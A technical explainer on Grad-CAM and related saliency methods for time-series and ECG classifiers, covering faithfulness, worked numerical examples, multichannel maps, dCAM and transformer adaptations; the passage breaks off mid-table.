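# Grad-CAM and other saliency maps for time-series classifiers: faithfulness and temporal resolution

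## What a saliency map says about a signal classifier

A saliency map rates how much each part of an input mattered to a trained model's prediction. For a time series, a signal measured at regular moments, the map holds one number per time step, or one per time step and channel if several sensors record at once. In a common example, the electrocardiogram (ECG), electrodes on the skin record the heart's electrical activity. A neural network assigns the trace to a class such as "infarction", and the map appears as a band of colour over the parts of the trace that supposedly led to that class. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is a widely used way to compute such a map. It comes from image recognition, and using it on signals raises the questions of whether the network relied on the coloured stretch and how precisely that stretch locates an event in time.

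### From a recording to a class score

Most signal classifiers take inputs of one fixed length, so engineers cut a long recording into windows, each of which the classifier receives as one input. At $f_s$ samples per second, a window of $L$ seconds contains $n = f_s \cdot L$ samples. The hop is the time between the starts of successive windows, and windows overlap when the hop is shorter than the window.

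In *Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, Strodthoff, Wagner and colleagues (2020) compared networks on PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,837 clinical ECGs. Each recording lasts 10 seconds at 100 samples per second. They split each one into seven windows of 2.5 seconds (250 samples) that overlap by half, and the network scores every window separately. For diagnoses they kept the highest output among the windows, and for age and sex they took the mean. A saliency map for such a network applies to one window's output, but the recording's final label may depend on a different window.

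A convolutional layer slides a short filter along the window. At each position, it multiplies the samples under the filter by the filter's weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a non-linear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2018, *Deep learning for time series classification*). A filter with three weights of 1/3 computes a moving average, so a lone spike of height 3 on a flat line becomes three neighbouring values of 1. In practice, training sets the weights. The output of one filter is a new series called a feature map, and each time position in it is called a cell. Because the same weights apply at every position, a filter that responds to a steep upstroke responds to it anywhere in the window.

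Layers also shorten the series. The stride is the number of positions a filter moves at each step, so a stride of 2 halves the length. Pooling layers, which replace a group of neighbouring cells with their mean or maximum, also have strides. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) tested a fairly typical ECG network with 22 convolutional layers and filters seven positions wide. Every two layers, the length halves and the number of feature maps doubles. A cell deep in such a network depends on a long stretch of input, called its receptive field.

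Many networks end with global average pooling, which replaces each feature map by its mean over time. A final layer then computes one number per class, the class score, also called the logit. With $A^k_t$ for cell $t$ of feature map $k$, $T$ for the number of cells, and $w^c_k$ and $b_c$ for the learned weights and constant of class $c$, the score is

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_k w^c_k \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} A^k_t .$$

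Softmax turns the scores of all classes into probabilities that sum to one. Average pooling discards where in the window a filter responded, so a method that draws a map over time has to use the cells before the pooling, or the input itself.

### The main families of map

Saliency maps are a form of post-hoc explanation, which analyses a trained model without changing it. Theissler, Spinnato and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI for Time Series Classification*, contrast post-hoc explanation with models such as decision trees, whose structure a person can follow directly.

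The simplest map is the input gradient $\partial s_c / \partial x_t$, the rate at which the class score changes when sample $x_t$ changes slightly. It measures sensitivity, which can differ from contribution: where a strong feature has already pushed the score to a plateau, the gradient is near zero. Integrated gradients address this by accumulating gradients along a straight path from a neutral baseline $\hat{x}$, for instance a flat line, to the actual signal. Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, give the formula as

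$$IG_t(x) = (x_t - \hat{x}_t)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial x_t}\bigg|_{\hat{x} + a(x-\hat{x})} da .$$

The values add up exactly to the difference between the signal's score and the baseline's score, a property called completeness. If the signal scores 4 and a flat-line baseline scores 1, the values sum to 3. A related method, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the score backwards through the network and divides it at each layer in proportion to what each input contributed.

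Activation-based methods such as Grad-CAM use the feature maps of a late layer. They weight each map by its importance for the class, sum the weighted maps, and stretch the result to the length of the input window.

Other methods change the input and record how the output changes. The simplest is occlusion. *Interpretable Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Heart Disease Classification* describes a study that set segments of the ECG to zero to find the ones its network needed. LIME fits a simple model, such as a linear regression, to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of one input, and uses the fitted coefficients as importance values. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory. The Shapley value of a part of the input is its average effect on the output over the possible combinations of the other parts. Unlike Grad-CAM, which needs a network that gradients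 can flow through, occlusion and LIME need only the classifier's outputs. They therefore work with any classifier, but they have to run it many times.

The review *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* reports that all these families are in current use on ECG networks. Arends and colleagues applied 12 methods to the same networks and heartbeats, and maps from different families correlated only weakly. The methods measure different quantities, so disagreement alone does not prove any of them wrong. But a reader who sees only one map in a publication cannot tell that another method would have highlighted a different part of the beat.

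### Faithful and plausible

A saliency map is faithful if it reflects what the model actually used to reach its output, and plausible if it agrees with what a human expert would point to. A map can have either quality without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew this distinction for language-processing models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, where they found that researchers often confused the two.

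In *Mixed Signals*, Varam, Aminosharieh Najafi and Atienza (2026) planted artefacts in ECG recordings and trained networks on them to detect myocardial infarction (heart attack). One artefact was a calibration pulse, which the recording equipment produces, at the start of the recording. It appeared in 98% of the infarction recordings and 2% of the others, so the network could learn that the pulse means infarction. On new recordings, where the pulse occurred at random in half the cases, the pulse alone could flip 91% of the network's infarction calls. Mains hum, planted in the same way, flipped 81%, and a filter that removed detail above about 20 Hz flipped 75%. These tests show what these particular networks depend on, which is seldom known for a network trained on hospital data. The percentages are not estimates of how often ordinary ECG networks fail like this, because Varam and colleagues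 kept only networks that the shortcut clearly harmed.

Suppose a cardiologist receives two maps for the network with the calibration pulse. The first colours the pulse at the left edge of the trace, before the first heartbeat. This map is faithful, but the cardiologist will probably think the method is broken, because no sign of disease could appear there. The second colours the ST segment, the stretch after each beat's main spike where doctors look for infarction. This map is plausible but misleading, and it may lead the cardiologist to approve the network for a hospital where the pulse has no connection with disease. In the experiment, the networks' AUC for infarction was only 0.67 to 0.69 on recordings where the pulse was unrelated to disease. (AUC is the chance that a random recording with an infarction scores higher than a random recording without one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The AUC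 rose to 0.84 to 0.86 after a language model edited the networks' weights to switch off the shortcut.

Researchers make the cardiologist's inference in published papers. In *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram to distinguish cavotricuspid isthmus dependence*, a study of rapid rhythms in the heart's upper chambers, the maps highlighted the activity of those chambers, and the researchers took this as a reason for greater confidence in clinical use. *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis* goes further and concludes that Grad-CAM maps confirmed that the network analyses ECGs much as trained cardiologists do. Both arguments assume that the maps are faithful, which agreement with experts cannot establish. If independent tests had shown this, a map that highlights the expected part of the beat would be good evidence about the network.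 Without them, the agreement shows only that the map is plausible. The second study also used its maps for discovery, and singled out the downslope of the main spike as crucial for telling male from female ECGs. Cardiologists have no settled expectation to compare with that result, so it depends entirely on the maps being faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the map. They also argue that an explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when a text classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would perform better, even though the highlights reveal nothing about how the classifier works. Jia,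 Zhu and Lv (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias*, raise a similar concern that an appealing heatmap may lead doctors to accept a wrong classification.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any map simplifies the model's computation, so anyone who looks hard enough will always find an input on which the map is unfaithful. They recommend asking how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

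### Two questions inside "faithful"

Researchers use "faithful" for two different properties, both distinct from plausibility. The first is that the numbers in the map match what each part of the window contributed to the class score as the network computed it. Completeness is a requirement of this kind, but it is weak on its own, since a map that put the whole difference on a single arbitrary sample would also satisfy it. The second is that the output changes when someone alters the highlighted samples. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (Löffler, Lai and colleagues, 2022) defines faithfulness in this second way, as high relevance going together with high influence on the prediction.

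A saliency map can correctly mark the part of a signal that produced the class score even when erasing that part would barely change the score. Suppose a network ends with a maximum over time instead of an average, and a window contains two nearly identical abnormal beats. A filter responds with 5.0 to the first beat and 4.9 to the second, and the class score is the larger value. A map that follows the computation marks only the first beat, because the whole score came from it. But erasing that beat lowers the score only to 4.9, because the second beat's response becomes the maximum. An occlusion map that removed one beat at a time would therefore be almost blank, although the prediction depends entirely on the presence of an abnormal beat.

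The opposite error can also occur when setting samples to zero produces a signal unlike anything in the training data. The output may then change because of the signal's odd shape, not because the erased samples carried information. Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, give this as a reason for caution about their own deletion results. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so each test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions, and verdicts can vary with the task and the model.

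A saliency map can also narrow the search to a region of the signal, and altering the waveform can then identify which property of that region affects the output. In *ECG-guided non-invasive estimation of pulmonary congestion in patients with heart failure*, researchers computed a saliency value for every sample and found that over 95% of the highest values lay within the 400 milliseconds before a beat's main spike. They then generated artificial ECGs, systematically varied parts of the waveform, and found that the output was most sensitive to the height of the P wave, the small bump before the spike.

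### Why signals are harder to check than images

Theissler and colleagues give the example of a picture of a rooster. If the map marks the comb, anyone can see what the classifier used and why that makes sense. A highlighted stretch of a signal is seldom this easy to interpret. Löffler and colleagues point out that even a domain expert cannot easily judge whether such a map captures the network's reasoning or the features in the data that really distinguish the classes.

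One coloured location on a saliency map can stand for several properties of the signal. Arends and colleagues note that colour on the T wave, the hump after the main spike, could refer to its height, its shape, or the QT interval, which ends there. Delays are even harder to interpret. In first-degree atrioventricular block, the interval between the start of the P wave and the start of the main spike is too long. If a network had correctly learned this, its map might colour the P wave, the spike or the flat line between them, and an expert would have little reason to reject any of the three.

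Other properties have no specific location in time. The mains hum in the networks of Varam and colleagues runs through the entire recording, so a faithful map has no particular stretch to mark. Vielhaben and colleagues built a similar case with speech by adding noise only to recordings of the spoken digit zero. The resulting classifier labelled 98% of noisy recordings "zero" whatever the speaker had said. Its map over time differed visibly from that of a normal classifier only in the silence before and after the word. When they converted the same relevance values into a map over frequencies, the values concentrated below 50 Hz, where the noise was.

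Their ECG example is more problematic because the map over time looked right. The network sorted single heartbeats into five types with 95.3% accuracy. For a normal beat, the time map highlighted the QRS complex, the main spike, which is what a cardiologist would hope to see. But the frequency map of the same beat gave a large share of the relevance to frequency zero, which is the mean of the signal. Across the test set, the mean was the most relevant component for 44.3% of beats.

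The two maps are consistent, since Vielhaben and colleagues derived one from the other and the two have equal totals. A class score based on the mean could produce a map that looks like a heartbeat. If the score is proportional to the mean of the window, each sample contributes its value divided by $n$, times a constant. The tallest samples therefore contribute most, and in an ECG these usually belong to the QRS complex. A cardiologist who sees colour there will naturally assume that the shape of the beat decided the class.

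## How Grad-CAM is computed on a one-dimensional signal

Grad-CAM extends class activation mapping (CAM), an older method for networks that end with global average pooling and one final layer. In these networks, the class score is a sum over the time positions in the last feature map, and CAM plots the terms of that sum in time order. Grad-CAM computes the weights in those terms from gradients, so it also works on networks that end differently.

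### CAM on time series

Wang, Yan and Oates (2016), in *Time Series Classification from Scratch with Deep Neural Networks*, brought CAM from images to signals, together with a network built to suit it: three convolutional layers, global average pooling and a final layer. Swapping the order of the two sums in the class score gives

$$s_c = b_c + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} M^c_t, \qquad M^c_t = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_t .$$

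The series $M^c_t$ is the class activation map. It is high at cells where feature maps with large positive weights for the class are active, and negative where feature maps with negative weights dominate.

All convolutions in this network have a stride of 1, so it has one cell per input sample and the map lines up with the signal. If a network has fewer cells than samples, Wang and colleagues stretch the map to the input's length. On a dataset of simple shapes, the map peaked at a sharp drop for one class and covered a long plateau for another.

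The required ending reduced accuracy only a little on signals. The network had the best or joint-best result on 18 of 44 public datasets, more than any of the ten classifiers it was compared with. The loss was larger on images. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) reported that a standard image network misclassified 30.4% of images, while a version rebuilt for CAM misclassified 33.4%. They wanted a method that could produce a map for an existing network without rebuilding or retraining it.

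### Grad-CAM step by step

The network first processes one window in an ordinary forward pass, and the program stores the class score $s_c$ and the feature maps $A^k$ of a chosen layer. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, then gives the gradient of the class score with respect to each value in these maps, $\partial s_c / \partial A^k_t$.

Averaging these gradients over time gives each feature map a single weight:

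$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_t} .$$

The weighted sum of the feature maps is the raw map, and a ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero, turns it into the Grad-CAM map:

$$R^c_t = \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_t, \qquad L^c_t = \max(0,\, R^c_t) .$$

Two steps then prepare the map for display. Dividing it by its largest value puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, and interpolating between its cells makes it as long as the window. Interpolation adds no information about where the event was.

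Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer, where features are most specific to the classes but still have a position. In a very deep image network, they found that the map changed little between adjacent layers, except where the network downsampled its feature maps. The last layer may not suit every signal model. *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)* (Solís-Martín, Galán-Páez and Borrego-Díaz, 2023) applied Grad-CAM to a network that predicts how long an aircraft engine will keep working. The layer that scored best on the paper's quality measures was not the one customarily used in image processing.

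It also matters whether the gradient starts from the class score or from the probability after softmax. Selvaraju and colleagues use the score. Omae, Sakai and Takahashi (2023), in *FG-SSA*, define their version on the softmax output instead. With two classes $c$ and $d$, and $p$ for the probability of $c$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial A^k_t} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial (s_c - s_d)}{\partial A^k_t} .$$

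At $p = 0.99$ the factor in front is about 0.01, but later scaling the map to 0–1 hides this. The map still describes the difference between two class scores, whereas the original describes a single score. If a paper reports only "Grad-CAM", readers can't tell which of the two maps it shows.

### A worked example

Take a network with global average pooling, two feature maps and four cells:

$$A^1 = (0, 1, 4, 1), \qquad A^2 = (2, 2, 0, 0) .$$

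The final layer's weights for the class are 1 and −0.5, and its constant is zero. The means of the feature maps are 1.5 and 1, so the class score is $1 \times 1.5 - 0.5 \times 1 = 1.0$.

Raising any cell of the first feature map by 1 raises the map's mean by 0.25, and the score by the same amount. The same change in the second feature map lowers the score by 0.125. Within each map, the gradient is the same at all four cells, so averaging over time doesn't change it, and the Grad-CAM weights are 0.25 and −0.125.

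| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feature map × 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Second feature map × −0.125 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Raw map | −0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| After the ReLU | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The raw map adds up to 1.0, which is exactly the class score. For this network, then, each entry of the raw map is the amount that one cell contributed. (With a non-zero constant, the entries would add up to the score minus the constant.)

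CAM gives (−1, 0, 4, 1) for the same window, which is four times the raw Grad-CAM map because the network pools by taking the mean over four cells. Selvaraju and colleagues state in their main text that the Grad-CAM weights equal CAM's, but their appendix shows that the two differ by a factor equal to the number of cells, which disappears when the map is scaled for display. Wang and colleagues write pooling as a sum over time instead. The gradient at each cell is then the final weight itself, so the two sets of weights are equal.

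If the four cells come from a window of 16 samples, interpolation fills in the rest of the curve. The curve falls smoothly from 1 to 0.25 between the third and fourth cells, although the network computed no values there.

The equality between the raw map and the score depends on every cell of a feature map having the same gradient. If a network flattens its last feature maps into a fully connected layer, the gradient can differ from cell to cell, and Grad-CAM's average over time discards those differences. HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, omits that average.

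### What the ReLU removes

The ReLU sets the first cell's −0.25 to zero. The map now sums to 1.25, more than the score it is supposed to explain, because the ReLU removed the only contribution against the class.

It also makes two different cells look the same. At the first cell, only the second feature map responded, and it counted against the class. At the second cell, both feature maps responded, and their effects cancelled. Both cells are blank in the final map, so a blank stretch in a Grad-CAM map does not mean that the network ignored that part of the signal.

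Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU to keep only the features that raise the class score. They argue that negative regions probably belong to other classes in the image. Without the ReLU, their maps sometimes covered more than the object and located it less accurately. This experiment compared the maps with the positions of labelled objects, so it supports the ReLU as a way to make maps plausible, but it does not show that setting negative values to zero brings the map closer to the network's computation.

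A photograph can contain both a cat and a dog, but many signal classifiers choose between two exclusive labels, such as "infarction" and "normal", so evidence against one is evidence for the other. If the network labels a trace "infarction", a stretch that gave strong evidence for "normal" would interest a cardiologist, but the ReLU removes it from the map.

Selvaraju and colleagues also describe a counterfactual map, which recovers the evidence against the class that the ReLU removes. It reverses the sign of the gradients before averaging them and marks regions whose removal should make the network more confident in the class. In the worked example this map is (0.25, 0, 0, 0). Plotting the raw map with one colour for positive values and another for negative values would show the evidence for and against the class together. Dividing each map by its own maximum would hide the difference in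 strength between them, because the counterfactual map would become (1, 0, 0, 0) and its peak would look as bright as that of the map of evidence in favour, which was four times as strong.

### Several channels, one map

Everything so far applies to a signal with one channel. When several sensors record at once, an ordinary one-dimensional convolution adds them together in the first layer. For $D$ channels, with $v^k_{d,i}$ for the filter's weights, the output is

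$$A^k_t = f\Big(b_k + \sum_{d=1}^{D}\sum_{i} v^k_{d,i}\, x_{d,t+i}\Big) ,$$

where $f$ is the non-linear function. The sum over $d$ leaves a single series. Suppose a filter one sample wide has weights 1 and 1 for two sensors. Readings of 3 and 1 produce a 4, and so do readings of 0 and 4. Nothing in later layers can separate the two cases, and neither can a map that starts from those layers.

CAM and Grad-CAM then give one value per time step, regardless of the number of sensors. Boniol, Meftah and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *dCAM* with motion recordings of two badminton strokes, the smash and the clear. CAM highlighted a band of time across all six channels for each stroke, without indicating which aspect of the movement distinguished the two strokes. Similarly, on a 12-lead ECG (each lead is one view of the heart's electrical activity), the map shows a cardiologist which moment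 in the beat to look at, but not which lead.

### Networks that keep a channel axis

One fix is to change the network so that its feature maps have a row for each channel. The filters slide along one channel at a time, so the Grad-CAM map has a value for each channel and time step. Omae and colleagues built such a network for 15 acceleration signals from sensors on the back, arms and shoes, with fully connected layers that combine the signals after the convolutions. Each signal $s$ has its own feature maps and weights $\alpha^{s,k}$, and therefore its own Grad-CAM map. For standing with still hands, the maps indicated that the network did not use the signals from the left arm and left shoe.

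Omae and colleagues then ranked the signals by weight, repeatedly removing the lowest and training a new network on the rest. They could drop 6.55 of the 15 signals on average and still classify well. Because they retrained after every removal, this shows that the task can be done without those signals. The original network may still have relied on some of them, since a new network can learn to get the same information from another sensor.

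Separate filters are a disadvantage when the class depends on how channels relate. Boniol and colleagues tested this with synthetic recordings whose decisive segments were known. In the easier task, one class had a pattern inserted in two channels at random times. In the harder task, both classes had inserted patterns, but in one class two of them occurred at the same moment. A network with separate filters and global average pooling classified the easier task perfectly with ten channels, but scored 53% to 54% on the harder one, where guessing gives 50%. It never compares channels, because it processes each one alone and then averages. The fully connected layers of Omae and colleagues can make such comparisons, but with them the raw map no longer exactly matches the class score.

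*XCM* (2020) describes a network designed to have both. Two-dimensional filters extract features from each variable separately, one-dimensional filters extract features over time from all variables together, and later layers merge the results. Applying Grad-CAM to the two-dimensional feature maps shows which variables mattered, and applying it to the one-dimensional maps shows when. *XCM* calls these explanations faithful and illustrates them on a synthetic dataset. But both sets of feature maps come before the layers that merge them, so the simple arithmetic of the worked example does not apply. Boniol and colleagues did not test XCM, but they did test MTEX-CNN, a related network that also processes the channels separately before merging them. It reached only 58% to 60% on the harder task with ten channels.

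With a single channel, there are no variables to tell apart, and XCM is just a convenient network for producing maps. *Saliency Map-Guided Knowledge Discovery for Subclass Identification with LLM-Based Symbolic Approximations* (Bohne, Windler and Atzmueller, 2025) uses it this way, with one value between 0 and 1 for each of 256 time steps. One of the paper's datasets contains hand gestures, with the three axes of an accelerometer joined end to end as one signal, so a position in the map identifies both the axis and the moment.

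*Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (Ragonesi, Fresca and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of arranging the same input to a network. In Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, an extra pathway conducts electricity between the upper and lower chambers of the heart, and the network had to place that pathway in one of 24 regions. The data were 8,842 simulated 12-lead ECGs, each 200 time steps long.

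Laying the 12 leads end to end gave 92.0% accuracy. The strides of this network multiply to 20, which leaves about ten cells per lead. Its filters, 100, 20 and 20 positions wide, give each cell a receptive field of 480 samples, more than two whole leads. A coloured cell within one lead's section may therefore get its value from a neighbouring lead. Feeding the leads in as 12 channels gave the best accuracy, 95.5%, but only one map value per time step for all 12 leads.

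The third arrangement treats the ECG as a single-channel image, 200 steps high and 12 leads wide. It reached 95.0%. Because the network uses a stride of 1 throughout, its Grad-CAM map has one value for every lead and time step. Ragonesi and colleagues chose this network for their explanations.

Although each lead has its own column, the network mixes information across leads. The filters are squares nine positions wide, so the first layer combines up to nine leads. Three such layers extend a cell's receptive field by 12 columns on either side, which covers all 12 leads from any column. High values in the column for lead V2 therefore mean that features centred on V2 mattered, but those features may include information from any other lead. Ragonesi and colleagues list as a limitation that interactions between leads may influence the scores.

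Their main finding about leads is that V2 contributed most. They ranked the leads by multiplying each Grad-CAM map, which was broad and covered several leads at once, by guided backpropagation, a version of the input gradient that discards negative values as it passes back through the network. An earlier sensitivity study of the same simulated heart had also singled out V2, which makes the ranking more credible. Since every ECG came from one virtual patient, V2's importance may partly reflect how that heart lies in the chest.

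Standard Grad-CAM gives each feature map one weight for all channels and time steps, even when the map has a channel axis. Solís-Martín and colleagues let this weight vary by sensor and time step in their engine model, which takes 20 sensor series of 160 steps. They add a mean over time for each series and a mean over the series for each time step to the overall mean of the gradients, with adjustable factors $\beta$ and $\sigma$. The user must choose these factors, because the network does not determine them.

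### dCAM: recovering the channel by reordering

Boniol and colleagues designed dCAM (dimension-wise class activation map) for networks that compare channels from the first layer on. Each filter weight applies to a particular position in the input, so reordering the channels changes the output, and dCAM makes use of this effect.

With three sensors a, b and c, the network receives three rows: (a, b, c), (b, c, a) and (c, a, b). It applies the same filters to every row, and each filter covers all three positions in the row and slides along time. After global average pooling, CAM yields one value per row and time step. A high value in a row means that sensor order produced evidence for the class, but it does not yet identify the sensor responsible.

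To find it, Boniol and colleagues feed the trained network many random orderings of the sensors, 100 in their experiments, without retraining. For each sensor $d$, place $p$ and time $t$, they average the CAM values of all rows in which $d$ stood at $p$. If a sensor is irrelevant at that moment, its average should be about the same wherever it stands. If the sensor matters, some places should give much higher or lower values than others. With $\bar M_{d,p,t}$ for these averages, the result is

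$$\text{dCAM}_{d,t} = \operatorname{Var}_p\big(\bar M_{d,p,t}\big)\cdot \mu_t ,$$

where the variance runs over places and $\mu_t$ is, up to a constant, the mean activation at time $t$. So $\mu_t$ selects the moment and the variance selects the sensor.

Suppose sensor a averages 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 in the three places, while b averages 0.4 in each. Both have a mean of 0.4. The means always match because, for every ordering, each sensor stands once in each place and so passes through every row. Since the mean can't distinguish the sensors, dCAM uses the variance instead, which is about 0.13 for a and zero for b, so it marks a.

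Boniol and colleagues measured how well maps found the inserted patterns by the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect and a random map with ten channels scores about 0.02. On the harder task with ten channels, dCAM scored 0.43 and 0.50 on two datasets with a residual network, its best-performing type, while the maps from separate filters scored 0.03 and 0.04. On the easier task, where each channel can reveal the class alone, the simpler design with separate filters located the evidence better, scoring 0.92 and 0.79 compared with 0.38 and 0.70 for dCAM with the same type of network.

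More channels make the problem harder. With 100 channels in the harder task, the dCAM networks' accuracy fell to 55–60%, and no dCAM map scored above 0.05. A map can reveal little about the task if the network has barely learned it. For real data, where the right answer is unknown, Boniol and colleagues suggest checking how many of the reordered inputs the network still classifies correctly, and distrusting the map if the share is low.

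They also applied dCAM to 76 sensor series from a surgical robot, using a network trained to recognise novice surgeons. An earlier study using plain CAM had highlighted the moments when a novice pulls the thread with the left hand. dCAM highlighted the same gesture and also identified a sensor involved in it, the angle of the left gripper.

The rearranged input does not appear to harm classification. Over 23 public datasets, the residual network's mean accuracy was 79.3% with it and 76.6% without. But dCAM requires a network trained on this input from the start, so it cannot explain an existing model. Unlike CAM's values, dCAM's are each a variance multiplied by a mean, so they are not contributions to the class score and do not add up to it. dCAM's performance on synthetic data is the reason to trust its ranking of sensors and moments.

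### Pairing Grad-CAM with the input gradient

An existing network with ordinary convolutions still has an input with separate channels, and gradients can flow all the way back to it. Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, used this in a study of depression. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity, here through 19 electrodes in windows of two seconds, or 400 samples. Grad-CAM on the last convolutional block, interpolated to 400 values, provided the timing. For the electrodes they computed input times gradient,

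$$x_{d,t}\cdot\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial x_{d,t}} ,$$

which has a value for every electrode $d$ and sample $t$.

The channel information in such a pair comes entirely from the input gradient. In their comparison of methods, the electrode ranking labelled Grad-CAM agreed closely with that of integrated gradients (a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means identical order). But Grad-CAM has no electrode axis in this network, so the ranking presumably came from input times gradient. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero also multiplies the input by a gradient, averaged along a path. Formulas this similar should agree, so the agreement is not evidence that Grad-CAM found the right electrodes.

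### Carrying Grad-CAM to transformers

Some recent ECG models replace the later convolutional layers with a transformer. In *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation*, Nolin-Lapalme, Sowa and colleagues (2026) trained one such model, DeepECG-SSL, on 1.9 million ECGs and then adapted it to recognise 77 heart conditions. Its convolutional encoder turns the trace into a sequence of vectors, called tokens, and the transformer updates each token with information from the others (self-attention).

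Grad-CAM requires only a set of time-ordered series and the gradients of the class score with respect to them. The usual adaptation to tokens treats each coordinate as a feature map. The formulas stay the same, with $h_{t,k}$, coordinate $k$ of token $t$, replacing $A^k_t$.

Applying Grad-CAM to a transformer's tokens assumes that token $t$ still represents the part of the signal it came from. In a convolutional network, the receptive field limits how far information can travel. Self-attention has no such limit, so a single layer can copy evidence from the last heartbeat into the first token. The map would then highlight the first beat because its token raised the score, even though the evidence came from the last beat. Taking the map from the convolutional encoder keeps the positions local, but puts the whole transformer between the feature maps and the class score. The gradients can then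 differ greatly between positions, and their average may represent none of them well.

The map also depends on how the model computes its output. If the model averages the final tokens and applies one linear layer, the raw map sums to the class score, as in the worked example. Many transformers instead compute the score from one special token added to the sequence. The other tokens in the final layer then have no effect on the score, so their gradients are zero and the map is blank across the whole signal. The user has to take the map from an earlier layer, before the last round of attention, and the result depends on which layer they choose.

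The sign of a weight is also harder to interpret with tokens. Convolutional feature maps usually come out of a ReLU and contain no negative values, so a feature map with a negative weight can only lower the raw map. Token coordinates can be negative, so a negative weight can also raise it. For example, a coordinate of −2 with a weight of −0.125 adds 0.25 to the map and would appear as support for the class.

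The map can again lose its separate values for each channel. If an encoder takes all 12 leads together, each token represents a moment, and the map has one value per moment, shared by all the leads. Dividing each lead into its own tokens would restore a value per lead, but self-attention would then mix information across leads as freely as it does across moments.

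## When Grad-CAM matches the model's arithmetic and when it does not

A network's head is the few final layers between its last feature maps and its class score. When the head is global average pooling followed by one linear layer, as in the earlier worked example, the raw Grad-CAM map exactly matches each cell's contribution to the score. With other heads, Grad-CAM can give a positive value to a cell that lowered the score.

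A useful yardstick is HiResCAM, which Draelos and Carin (2020) introduced in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. It starts from the same gradients as Grad-CAM. Instead of averaging them over time, it multiplies each gradient by the activation of the same cell:

$$H^c_t = \sum_k \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_t}\, A^k_t .$$

### Why pooling makes the map exact

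The argument needs a linear head, equal weights over time, and a map taken from the right layer. A linear head computes the class score as a weighted sum of all the cells plus a constant:

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_k \sum_t w^{c,k}_t A^k_t .$$

Here, each cell of each feature map may have its own weight. The gradient of the score with respect to a cell is that cell's weight, so $H^c_t$ is the sum of the score's terms at time $t$. Summed over all times, these entries equal the score minus the constant.

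This step is the core of Draelos and Carin's proof for networks that end in one fully connected layer. They compare it to regression, where the contribution of $x_1$ to $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is exactly $w_1x_1$. The network can have any number of convolutional layers, because the proof concerns only the arithmetic after them.

Grad-CAM also assumes that each feature map has the same weight at every time step. Global average pooling guarantees this by giving every cell of map $k$ the weight $w^c_k/T$. Grad-CAM's raw map is then identical to HiResCAM's and differs from CAM's only in scale.

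If the gradients vary over time, the totals of the two maps differ by

$$\sum_t H^c_t - \sum_t R^c_t = T \sum_k \operatorname{Cov}_t\!\left(\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_t},\, A^k_t\right),$$

where the covariance runs over the cells of one feature map. Grad-CAM's total is therefore too low when feature maps tend to be active where they count in favour of the class, and too high when they tend to be active where they count against it. A covariance of zero would make the totals agree, but individual cells could still be wrong.

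The remaining premise, that the feature maps come from directly before the pooling, is easy to overlook. In Wang and colleagues' fully convolutional network (FCN), batch normalisation, which rescales and shifts each feature map, and then a ReLU come between the last convolution and the pooling. At the convolution's output, the gradient is zero wherever the ReLU blocked the value and non-zero elsewhere, and Grad-CAM averages these together. HiResCAM is not exact there either, because it multiplies the gradient by the unshifted activation and so leaves out whatever the normalisation added. "Grad-CAM on the last convolutional layer" can therefore mean an exact or an inexact map, depending on whether the feature maps are taken after or before these two operations. Šarčević and Frid specify that they took their maps from the output of the final block, directly before global average pooling, which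 satisfies the premise.

In *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, Karjauv (2026) applies the final linear layer to each cell separately before pooling. Apart from the constant, this amounts to computing CAM for every class at once.

An exact map for one class may not show why that class won, so having the maps for all the classes matters. Suppose a stretch of an ECG adds 3 to the score for "infarction" and 4 to the score for "normal". The infarction map will be bright there, although the stretch favoured "normal". Subtracting the raw normal map from the raw infarction map gives −1 for that stretch, and with a pooled head this difference map is also exact.

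### What a flattened head changes

Many networks flatten their last feature maps into one long list of cells, each with its own weight, instead of pooling them. For example, suppose a single feature map has four cells with activations 4, 1, 0 and 3, the weights are 1, 0, 0 and −0.6, and the constant is zero. The class score is then $4 - 1.8 = 2.2$.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Sum |
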